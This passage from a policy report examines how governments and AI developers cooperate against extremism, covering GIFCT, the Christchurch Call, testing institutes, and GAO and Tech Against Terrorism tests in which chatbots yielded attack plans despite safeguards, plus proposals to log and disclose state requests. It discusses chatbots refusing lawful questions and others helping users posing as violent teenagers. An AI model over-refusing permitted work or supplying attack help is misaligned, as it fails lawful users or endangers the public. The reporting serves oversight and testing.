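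Anthropic probably gains more from GIFCT's knowledge of extremist language. GIFCT's academic research arm, based at King's College London, has compiled a guidebook for members that lists the keywords, phrases, images and memes of an online subculture that celebrates videos of attacks. GIFCT also translates extremist slogans and slurs for members, and has drafted a non-disclosure agreement to help members' investigators share information other than hashes.

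A developer could use such phrases in a classifier to recognise new propaganda as well as old. But the phrases also appear in news reports, court judgments and questions from a worried mother who has found one in her son's messages. A hash, by contrast, identifies a particular file that somebody judged extremist. A keyword list can therefore be more useful to a chatbot developer than the hash database but also more likely to block lawful requests, and the public can't read the list.

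### The Christchurch Call

Two months after the mosque attacks, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call. Governments and companies that support it promise to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online while respecting human rights and free expression. OpenAI and Anthropic joined in November 2023.

The pledge doesn't define terrorist or violent extremist content, so each developer can keep using its own definition. Nobody can penalise a company for breaking the pledge. The text is public, but it is hard to identify a change in either company's model that resulted from signing it.

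The pledge may soon have more practical influence. The Christchurch Call Foundation and its partner Digital Public Square are building the chatbot test that Windeler and Rice describe. The test uses AI to simulate conversations with a risk of radicalisation to violence, including some that glorify terrorist attacks. It could detect a chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager into admiring a killer, which a test about bomb-making would miss. But much of what people write in such conversations is lawful, so whoever writes the scoring rules will have to supply the definition that the pledge left out. If developers train their models to score well, those rules will matter more than the pledge's text.

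### Testing agreements with governments

The American and British governments each have an institute that tests advanced models. The US institute, part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

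When they renamed the institutes, both governments said the work would focus on dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Britain listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and said its institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Neither list included radicalisation, and testing whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent poses little threat to free expression.

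Both institutes have also studied what models say about politics. The British institute's research agenda includes "human influence", and its researchers worked with universities on experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with chatbots. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The experiments concerned ordinary politics, but researchers could use the same design to study extremist recruitment.

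In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it compared them with. This was reasonable to investigate, given the evidence of Chinese restrictions on models, but it meant that a government office scored the political content of a model's answers. CAISI also has voluntary testing agreements with American developers. If it began to score their models' answers for "anti-Americanism" or "anti-capitalism", two of the beliefs that Trump's memorandum NSPM-7 links to political violence, a developer might find it hard to ignore a bad result.

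The institutes and developers work out the tests largely in private and choose what to publish. Secrecy makes sense for weapons tests, because the questions and answers could help an attacker. It is much harder to justify for tests of persuasion, because it would hide which opinions the government had marked as dangerous.

### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, requested the tests. GAO described them in *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026.

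Investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The attacker wanted either to cause mass casualties with a homemade bomb or to do economic damage by attacking the electrical grid. The investigators tested whether the chatbot would produce information someone could use in an attack, such as a target, a time and a method.

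All four chatbots produced plans for terrorist attacks in under 12 hours. Each chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The plans contained some mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets.

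GAO's test had an advantage over the other forms of cooperation in that it didn't need a definition of extremism, since a plan to bomb a crowd is dangerous whatever the bomber believes.

The result is alarming but imprecise, because the investigators tested each chatbot only once. If each chatbot had an even chance of resisting these testers, the chance of all four failing would be about one in sixteen. So the safeguards probably fail more often than not against people this persistent, but the test can't show which company's safeguards are better. GAO also found that the information wasn't new, and that the chatbots assembled in hours what might otherwise take weeks or months. A second team working without AI would have helped check that comparison.

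The companies mostly replied that they keep improving their safeguards. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system and said it took the finding seriously, but it could not verify GAO's results. Google pointed out that the investigators had tested earlier models, which is a fair objection, though a company that releases new models every few months can raise it against almost any audit. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI said it works to improve safety with each release.

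GAO withheld details that could help an attacker and did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan, though it gave companies their findings on request. Withholding this information protects the public from the plans, but it also prevents users from learning whether their chatbot has improved.

Hassan has promised hearings early in the new Congress. Legislators are entitled to hold them, and a public hearing about bomb plans is a much better place to press developers than a private call. There is some risk that the subject will expand. In March, Pfluger (2026), a Republican congressman from Texas, sent GAO a separate request that also covers "tailored propaganda, misinformation, and recruitment content". Misinformation is often lawful, and GAO could not assess it without judging which claims are false and which of those are dangerous.

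### Tech Against Terrorism's tests

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorists online, built and paid for its own test. Its summer 2026 test of 27 models used almost 2,500 prompts, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026). The non-profit presented the results at the United Nations during Counter-Terrorism Week, so governments soon heard about them, though none is known to have commissioned the work.

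In October it published results from testing more than 130 models on hundreds of requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make. Some requests began with the user saying they intended to cause mass harm. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 overall. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026).

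This is a strict standard. If 300 of the requests concern mass casualties, a model that gives a complete answer to one such request in a thousand would still fail about a quarter of the time. The strictness is reasonable because an attacker needs only one good answer, but the headline figure doesn't distinguish a model that gave one complete answer from a model that answered everything.

It is also unclear how many of the failures came from chatbots that most people use. Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish account of the CBS report, attributes the three-in-five figure to models with their safeguards removed, whereas CBS applied it to AI models in general. Anadolu Ajansı's example is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. The original scored 97, and an altered copy scored about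 3.

*Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, also finds that such altered models have almost no guardrails. This limits what governments can gain by pressing a company for more refusals. If the developer makes its official chatbot stricter, the change affects a student who uses that chatbot but not someone running an altered copy on a home computer.

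The commentary also argues that it is fairest to judge a model by its guardrails, because developers can test and improve them between releases. That is right for requests that nobody should get help with, but for other requests a stricter guardrail is not necessarily better.

### Lawful questions

GAO was trying to obtain attack plans, so it had no reason to test lawful questions, such as a historian's questions about the Provisional IRA. Tech Against Terrorism's definition of failure also does not penalise a model for refusing lawful questions. This omission matters more in Tech Against Terrorism's case because it scores many models on a common scale, and developers can compete to improve their scores.

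Suppose a tester sends two models 300 dangerous requests and 300 lawful ones about terrorism. The first model refuses every dangerous request but also refuses 120 lawful ones. The second gives one complete answer about a mass-casualty weapon and refuses six lawful requests. Under the October rule, the first model can pass while the second fails. The first model may still be preferable, since a single weapon recipe could kill many people. But the result would not show that it refused two in five lawful requests, so the developer would have little reason to reduce those refusals.

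In March 2026 CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a similar test on ten chatbots, posing as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Eight chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. That is a serious failure, because the users presented themselves as children and had given signs of wanting to hurt people.

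### How strong the security case is

*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. ABC News cites authorities who say that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. It also reports Anthropic's disclosure that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with help from the company's model.

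The attacks in these cases might have succeeded without AI, since people built bombs and planned shootings long before chatbots existed. But a model can save an attacker weeks of work, so waiting for proof that AI was necessary would be reckless. Governments also know things about weapons and current plots that developers can't find out for themselves, and a small company may have no staff who can recognise a new group's slogans.

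The case for states and AI developers working together is strong when the aim is to stop models from giving operational help with attacks. A bomb squad commander can judge whether a plan would work without deciding whether a cause is extremist, and lawful users lose very little when the model refuses. The case is weaker for glorification and persuasion, where the testers have to judge opinions and a mistaken rule affects many people who have no violent plans.

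There is also little evidence of benefit. GIFCT reports how many hashes it holds and how often it activates its incident response, but these figures don't show how many dangerous uploads its members stopped or how many lawful ones they removed by mistake. Similarly, publishing a weakness found under the testing agreements doesn't show whether the developer fixed it, or how many harmless answers the model stopped giving along with the harmful one.

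Pfluger's request to GAO could help with this, though part of its scope is worrying. It asks how federal agencies work with technology companies "to detect, disrupt, and limit the use of AI by violent extremists", according to Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026). To answer that question properly, an auditor would have to ask the agencies what they requested of the companies, which definition of extremism they used and what the companies changed.

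## Conditions that keep cooperation from becoming covert speech regulation

Auditors would have an easier job if agencies had to record and publish what they ask of AI developers. Human rights groups, free speech lawyers and a few legislators have proposed such rules, mostly for social media. Officials could still warn a developer about a bomb recipe, but would find it much harder to get a political argument removed from a chatbot without anyone noticing.

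### What makes speech regulation covert

Covert speech regulation happens when the state seeks a limit on lawful speech, uses leverage over a company to get it, and hides its role. Leverage is anything the company wants or fears from the state, such as a contract or an investigation, and it can go unmentioned if both sides know about it. The state's role is hidden if the people affected by the limit have no practical way to learn that the state asked for it, even if no one lies.

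The hypothetical phone call from the purchasing official, who wanted a public chatbot to drop its sympathetic accounts of animal rights militants, fits the whole definition. Missouri's letters about Trump were also an attempt at coercion, but they don't fit because the attorney general announced them. Canada's ministers used their leverage over OpenAI mostly in public, and they wanted it to make reports to the police, not to limit what ChatGPT writes. The Metropolitan Police's requests about drill music are harder to classify, because the force didn't publicise them but has little leverage over Meta.

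The proposed conditions address different parts of this definition. Requiring officials to state a legal basis and limit their requests to operational danger keeps them away from lawful speech. Separating the state's roles reduces its leverage. Logs, notices and published refusals make its role harder to hide. Independent review checks whether officials and companies are meeting these conditions.

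### A ban without a record

On paper, the United States already forbids federal censorship. On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14149, "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship". It bars officials from using public resources to unconstitutionally abridge Americans' free speech, and it directed the attorney general to investigate the government's conduct over the previous four years.

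Two days later, the chairman of the FCC reopened a dismissed complaint against CBS over an interview with Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in the 2024 election. He later made a threat over Jimmy Kimmel, and the administration issued an order on "woke AI" and took measures against Anthropic that a judge found were probably retaliatory. But the administration also signed the two settlements on online speech, which mostly restrain the kind of conduct Trump's supporters accused Biden's officials of.

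The order's weakness is that it lets each administration decide what counts as censorship, and administrations recognize it much more readily in their predecessors' conduct than in their own. The order doesn't require officials to log calls and, like most executive orders, gives citizens no right to sue.

### What agencies and developers disclose now

In 2026 the Oversight Board sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain. It asked whether they had contacted AI companies to obtain users' prompts or models' answers, or to have a model produce or withhold specific information or promote or avoid particular opinions. It also asked for the legal justification for any such contact. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026), an article by a Board member, reports that no agency supplied the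 information.

Twelve of the 16 replied that they had no such information or no relevant policy. They were all six Brazilian agencies, Germany's network regulator, three Indian ministries, and Britain's Home Office and communications regulator, Ofcom. South Africa's communications department gave no formal answer. India's Election Commission refused, citing trade secrets and commercial confidence, and refused again on appeal. Britain's science and technology department said the request would cost too much to answer, then did not reply when the Board narrowed it. The Metropolitan Police said it had no policy on the subject and would neither confirm nor deny the rest.

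"No information held" may simply mean that nobody made a request, which is quite likely for an agency such as Brazil's data protection authority. It could also mean that an official made a request by telephone and kept no note, or that a different agency made it. The Metropolitan Police's refusal to confirm or deny is no more revealing, although the force runs Britain's referral unit. Police who give that answer have to give it whether or not they hold anything, because otherwise the refusal would show that they did. The Board's results therefore show only that a well-funded body with lawyers could not find out whether governments are secretly editing chatbots.

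American records are no easier to get. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, asked for the text of the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release, and for records showing the framework's legal authority. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself, and withheld them all in full. The framework probably concerns security more than speech, and parts of it may well be sensitive, but it is hard to see why the legal authority for a voluntary scheme should be secret.

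Developers publish somewhat more, though mainly about government requests for user data. According to Asare-Kyei, OpenAI and Anthropic both report how many government requests they receive for users' prompts and the model's answers, how many they comply with, and how many accounts are affected. OpenAI also publishes its policy on government requests to remove or restrict content. It says it considers the effect on human rights and may tell the user where the law allows. The Oversight Board notes that Google and Meta have pages on government requests to remove content. Google also explains when it will give a foreign government data about a user.

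None of these figures for prompts and accounts would reveal a request to change what a model writes. A count of removals can include a video that was taken down, but it has no obvious category for a minister's request that a developer be "more careful" about a separatist movement.

### A stated legal basis

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) brings together technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups to work on free expression and privacy. In October 2025 it published its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, written with a working group that included Google and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The brief lists jawboning among the informal ways that governments influence AI, and cites Missouri's threat to investigate developers. GNI recommends that companies judge every intervention by the human rights test of legality, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality,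 and concedes that informal interventions often have difficulty meeting the legality requirement.

If officials had to cite a law in each request, a ministry could not ask for something merely because the minister disliked it. Officials need no statute to talk to a developer, and a police officer who sees a model explain how to derail a train should not have to consult a lawyer before reporting it. The officer could meet the requirement with one sentence citing a general duty to prevent crime, because the law cited need not be a power to give orders. The same duty would look strained as the basis for a request about an essay on the ANC.

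A legal basis helps only if the law is narrow, and legislatures decide that. Indian officials, for example, can cite section 79 in notices to X about almost anything. On 8 December 2026 the British government began consulting on whether the Online Safety Act should cover chatbots, with a focus on illegal content, according to EconoTimes' *AI Chatbot Influence Requests May Leave No Public Record, Board Member Says* (2026). A clear statute would give officials a better option than informal phone calls, but a new regulator that could fine developers would also give the state more leverage over them.

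### Written and logged requests

A log of government requests would give ordinary users some of the evidence that the *Murthy* plaintiffs got only by suing. Under GNI's guidance, both the government and the company should document each intervention, and companies should decide in advance what to do when officials won't put a request in writing. The simplest policy would be not to act on a request until officials put it in writing.

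Several American proposals go further and require publication. The Washington Times (2021) describes a bill by Senator Marco Rubio that put the duty on companies, with fines of $50,000 a day. Knight Institute's *Toward a Jawboning Transparency Act* (2023), by Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute, puts that duty on officials instead. So does the *Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency (SMART) Act* (2024), drafted by the free speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE). The JAWBONE Act now before the Senate includes its own reporting portal.

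| Proposal | Who reports | Deadline | Secret matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubio's bill, 2021 | Companies | 7 days | Exceptions for law enforcement and national security |
| Duffield's draft, 2023 | Officials | End of the next business day | Redaction under freedom of information exemptions |
| FIRE's SMART Act, 2024 | White House budget office | 72 hours | No exception |
| JAWBONE Act, 2026 | Agencies | At least every 120 days | Redaction; classified material left out |

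Duffield argues for disclosure because it doesn't require anyone to decide first which messages are coercive, a question that has divided American judges since *Bantam Books*. Officials publish all the messages, and readers, courts and voters can argue about the tone afterwards.

FIRE's draft bill is the most demanding. It covers any message from a federal employee or contractor about a platform's treatment of content, including its policies, and the published entry must give the reason for the message, any working relationship with the company and the statutory authority. FIRE argues in *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* that the bill would cover chatbots. That is less certain than FIRE suggests, because the bill refers to content "published on a covered platform", and government lawyers could argue that a private answer to one user is not published. The bill also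 exempts the president and vice president, whose requests a developer would be most reluctant to refuse.

#### Live investigations

Suppose police learn that a group is using a chatbot to design an incendiary device, and ask the developer to block that design. Under FIRE's draft bill, a description of the request would be on a public website within three days. The group would learn that the police knew about the device, and could change the design or flee. FIRE has no good answer to this case, and no government would accept the bill without one.

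But a blanket exception for security would be nearly as bad. Officials would describe requests about extremism as security matters more readily than any others, so the log would omit requests about terrorism while still recording all those about topics such as vaccines.

A better rule would separate recording from publishing. The official would log every request on the day it is made, and a court could delay publication, for example by six months at a time, if the agency shows that publishing would harm a particular investigation. The agency would still publish the number of delayed entries. Most requests to change a model should not need a delay, because investigations usually concern particular people and a change to a model affects everyone who uses it.

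Police and companies have long had similar arrangements for user data. In 2017 the US Justice Department limited its use of gag orders so that companies could tell users sooner that the government had demanded their data, as Global Network Initiative's *New Limits on US Government “Gag Orders” Will Advance the Rights* (2017) describes. Under GitLab's *Guidelines for Law Enforcement Requests*, police can ask the company, which hosts software code, to delay closing a suspect's account if closing it would jeopardise an investigation, and GitLab decides case by case. Neither arrangement requires all police activity to stay secret permanently.

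#### Officials who stop sending warnings

Logging can also discourage useful warnings, even when they contain nothing secret. An analyst who notices that a model will write convincing recruitment posts for ISIS may decide that emailing the developer isn't worth the trouble if the email will appear on a website and in a hostile senator's speech. Senator Cantwell had much the same worry about the JAWBONE Act.

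The paperwork is a minor problem. An analyst who logs twenty warnings a week at five minutes each would spend under two hours on it. A short form could be modelled, for example, on the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Request Components for Access to Subscriber Information Under Voluntary Disclosure Regime*, which has boxes for the target, the alleged offence and the legal basis of a request for user data.

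Fear of blame is harder to remove. A legislature could make logging a message safer than hiding it by presuming that a logged message is lawful persuasion if it includes reasons and no threat. It could also require less detail for messages that only share information ("this model produced this text") than for those that request a change. Duffield's draft covers only requests, but defines them broadly enough to include encouraging a company to consider an action. FIRE's draft covers nearly everything, which will discourage more analysts.

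Officials would still hold back some useful warnings. Nobody has measured how many, so the choice depends on whether losing those warnings seems worse than allowing covert speech regulation. A lost warning about operational help with attacks could lead to deaths, so the law should make such warnings as easy as possible to send. But an official who decides not to send an email about lawful but unwanted speech because the public might read it has probably made the right decision.

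### Operational danger and not viewpoint

GNI recommends that any limits on a model's output focus on illegal content. It also warns that rules requiring particular ideologies or political perspectives are more likely to harm human rights, and that restrictions on training data tend to have wider effects than intended. Limiting officials' informal requests to operationally dangerous content would be stricter than GNI's recommendation. Glorifying terrorism is illegal in Britain, for example, but a eulogy for a dead bomber doesn't help anyone build a bomb, so officials who wanted a model to refuse to write one would have to use the statute instead of an informal request.

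Critics can fairly reply that the same paragraph often conveys both a capability and a viewpoint. A history of the Provisional IRA may explain how its mortars worked. Advice on organising in small cells that don't know one another helps both terrorists and dissidents in Minsk. Persuasion is the most awkward case. The ability to talk a lonely teenager into violence is dangerous, but a tester can't score it without reading what the model says about the cause.

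One way to sort these requests is to change the political cause and see whether the request still makes sense. Instructions for a mortar are equally dangerous in the hands of republicans, loyalists or anyone else, so a request that a model stop explaining mortars does not depend on the cause. But if an official wants the model to stop explaining why republicans took up arms, and has no complaint about it doing the same for loyalists, the request concerns a viewpoint.

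The test also applies to some requests about persuasion. An official can ask a developer to stop its model from urging users to commit violence for any cause, but one who asks only about Islamist recruitment should have to explain why the request leaves out the same pitch from a neo-Nazi group. Sometimes there will be a reason, such as a wave of attacks by one movement, and the written request should state it.

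The test fails when an official picks a rule that looks neutral but mainly affects one side. A request to refuse "all justifications of political violence" applies to every cause, yet it would block lawful speech, including the essay on the ANC and nearly everything written in favour of the American Revolution. Officials should therefore also have to show an operational danger, which a history essay does not pose. Where real doubt remains, as with flattering accounts of mass killers, the state can argue its case in public and let the developer decide.

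### Separating the testers from the rest of the state

A body that tests models should have no power to fine a developer, buy from it or prosecute it, and should not pass on a developer's refusals to anyone who has such power. As the American disputes over coercion illustrate, even a mild request can frighten a company if the sender, or another part of the same government, has power over it.

The United States and Britain both house their AI testing bodies in departments that also have regulatory responsibilities. CAISI, which tests models for the United States, is in the Commerce Department, which also controls exports of advanced chips. Britain's AI Security Institute is in the science and technology department, which is responsible for the Online Safety Act.

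Governments have a sensible reason to let one team test models and share the results with both regulators and military buyers. A regulator that can't see test results will write bad rules, an army that buys a model needs to know whether it is safe, and small countries can hardly afford several expert teams. But testers can send results about weapons to regulators through a published procedure without also reporting that a developer was uncooperative about political essays. This separation would matter most for tests of persuasion and least for tests of whether a model helps people make nerve agents, where few people object to pressure on the developer.

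Separating the two offices reduces accidental leverage over developers, but it works only if the minister in charge of both respects the separation. A government determined to punish a developer will still find a way, as Anthropic found.

### Notice to users

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to tell users when a legal restriction, a government request or informal pressure has led a model to refuse or alter an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. It gave Meta similar advice about deleted posts, and Meta began sending such notices in 2024. The Santa Clara Principles, which civil liberties groups first published in 2018 and later expanded, call on companies to name the state actor involved unless the law forbids it, and to disclose any informal working relationship with state bodies over flagging content.

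With a notice, the student whose essay is refused would at least know whether to blame the company or a ministry. But a model can't reliably explain its own refusals, such as the one in which Gemini cited Thai law. When Facebook deletes a post, an employee or a program has recorded a reason, whereas a refusal that comes from training may reflect thousands of graded answers, only some influenced by a government.

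So the notice has to come from the company's records, and whether that is possible depends on where the developer puts the restriction. A filter that blocks one subject in one country can display a fixed message naming the law or the ministry, and the developer can switch the filter off. Models, by contrast, are hard to retrain, which is why GNI tells governments to be especially careful. If a developer agrees to a state's request, it should use a filter limited to that country, much as social media companies block a post in one country and leave it up elsewhere.

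For changes made in training, the best substitute is a public register that lists what a government asked for and which version of the model changed. The register would also fill a gap in Duffield's draft. Under the draft, notices go to the person whose account an official named, but a request to change a model doesn't name anyone.

Notices tell attackers little about the limits that they can't already learn from a refusal. A bigger risk is that people stop reading notices, as they have with cookie banners. Notices that appear only when a state was involved should be rare enough to avoid this. If they are common, people ought to know that states are involved that often.

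### Independent review

A log of requests is of little use if the agency making them also decides what to leave out. GNI wants independent judicial bodies to decide who is responsible for illegal content. Under Duffield's draft, a person could sue to see a withheld report, and a judge could read it in private. Another bill, the *Transparency in Bureaucratic Communications Act* (2024), would have required inspectors general to report on agencies' contacts with online services, but it lapsed in the U.S. Congress.

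All of these reviewers have weaknesses. Courts are slow and act only after someone complains. Inspectors general can investigate without a complaint, but they work inside the executive branch, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in the first week of his second term. Suzor, in *An Export We Don't Want*, proposes continuous oversight by independent experts. Suzor sits on the Oversight Board and so has some stake in the idea, but the drill case is good evidence for it. The Board depended on Meta to refer that case, so a reviewer of AI models would need the right to choose its own cases.

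The reviewer would also need to be able to test the model. Suzor warns that many of the refusals the Board found could come from poor checking by the companies rather than deliberate censorship. A reviewer who reads only the government's letters can't tell which is the cause, but would have a fair chance if they could also query the old and new versions of a model and ask the developer why they differ.

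Judges already read secret evidence when they approve warrants, and a government request to change a chatbot's answers is seldom more sensitive than that evidence. This weakens the objection governments will raise, that outsiders can't be trusted with secrets about terrorism.

### Published refusals by companies

Under the Santa Clara Principles, companies should report how many state requests they acted on and how many they didn't, which state body sent each request, and whether the request was based on the law or on the company's own rules. The number of refusals is useful because a company that never refuses is in effect letting the state decide.

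Some companies already publish figures on the government requests they receive. *Government Information Requests*, published by Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, lists 44 demands for user data in the second half of 2025. Automattic produced some information in 90 per cent of the 20 American cases and in none of the 24 from other countries. In the first half of 2024, it also received two government requests to remove content, from Spain and Italy, and removed nothing. These numbers are small, but publishing them lets anyone see that the company refuses some requests.

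Developers may fear that publishing a refusal will provoke the government they refused. An AI company that hopes for a defence contract has more to lose than a blogging service. If all the large developers publish their refusals on the same day in the same format, none stands out, and an official who makes an improper request has to expect that somebody will report it.

The Santa Clara Principles' *A Note to Regulators* opposes legally requiring companies to publish government requests. It warns that mandates could cost small companies more than they can afford and could give governments a pretext to restrict speech. The concern about cost makes sense for a company with ten employees, but it is weaker for the few developers whose models hundreds of millions of people use. A duty to publish what governments ask for would also be an odd way to restrict speech. The principles do call on governments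 to report their own requests and to stop forbidding companies to publish them, except where a clear law makes the ban necessary.

Counting government requests will not be enough for AI, because one request to a developer could change every answer on a subject. The Oversight Board wants companies to explain their responses to requests at every stage from training to deployment. That is the right scope, but Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that the Board's advice is less detailed than what it usually gives Meta. A useful record of each request would include what the official asked for, what the developer changed and how many users the change could affect.

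### A request about a manifesto

In a hypothetical case, a European democracy has banned a group that burns army vehicles. The group's manifesto has 52 pages arguing that conscription is slavery and eight explaining how to build an incendiary device and avoid cameras. An interior ministry official telephones a developer that is bidding to supply the ministry's translation software, and asks it to stop its model from summarising the manifesto.

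With no conditions in place, the developer probably agrees, because the request sounds reasonable, the group is violent, and the contract is worth more to the developer than a few summaries. The model then refuses to explain what the group believes, whether the person asking is a journalist or a father who has found the document on his son's laptop. This is covert speech regulation even if the official never thought about the contract.

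If all the conditions apply, the ministry's lawyers first look for a legal basis. The country's law forbids inviting support for the group or possessing instructions useful to terrorists. A neutral summary of the argument about conscription falls under neither ban, so the lawyers can support only a request about the eight pages.

The official then has to make the request in writing, and sends an email citing the statute, with examples of the model explaining the device attached. The email is logged the same day. Police are still looking for the person who designed the device, so a judge lets the ministry withhold the log entry for six months. The ministry's monthly total still shows one delayed request.

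The minister still wants the other 52 pages included, because a good summary may win the group more readers than its own bad writing would. Asking whether the ministry would object if the group supported a different cause settles most of the dispute. The ministry has never objected to summaries of manifestos by violent groups that support conscription. The minister is worried that people might agree with this group's argument, which is an objection to a viewpoint. The model can report that the group calls on readers to join it, but shouldn't write the call itself.

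Because the ministry is also a customer, the request comes from a police unit that has no part in the purchase, and the staff who assess the bids are not shown the developer's answer. In a small ministry, they may still hear about it informally. The ministry therefore also publishes its reasons for choosing the winning bid, which a losing developer can challenge.

The developer adds a filter for that country. Users who ask for the eight pages see a message that the model has left out instructions for a weapon at the interior ministry's request. The message names the statute and includes a link for complaints. If police can show that even this message would alert the designer, the judge can delay disclosing the ministry's name for as long as the log entry is delayed.

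An independent reviewer then sends the model 100 requests about the device and 100 about the group's ideas. The model refuses 97 of the requests about the device, as intended, but it also wrongly refuses 31 of those about the group's ideas, apparently because the filter has been reacting to the group's name. The reviewer reports this to the developer and the ministry, and the developer narrows the filter.

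At the end of the year, the developer reports one request from the ministry, which it accepted for eight pages and refused for 52. A rival that received the same request by phone and blocked the whole manifesto must report that too, and its users can ask why. Neither company has to summarise the manifesto, and a developer may still decide to avoid the document entirely. But if the ministry asked for that decision, the developer can no longer let users think it was its own.
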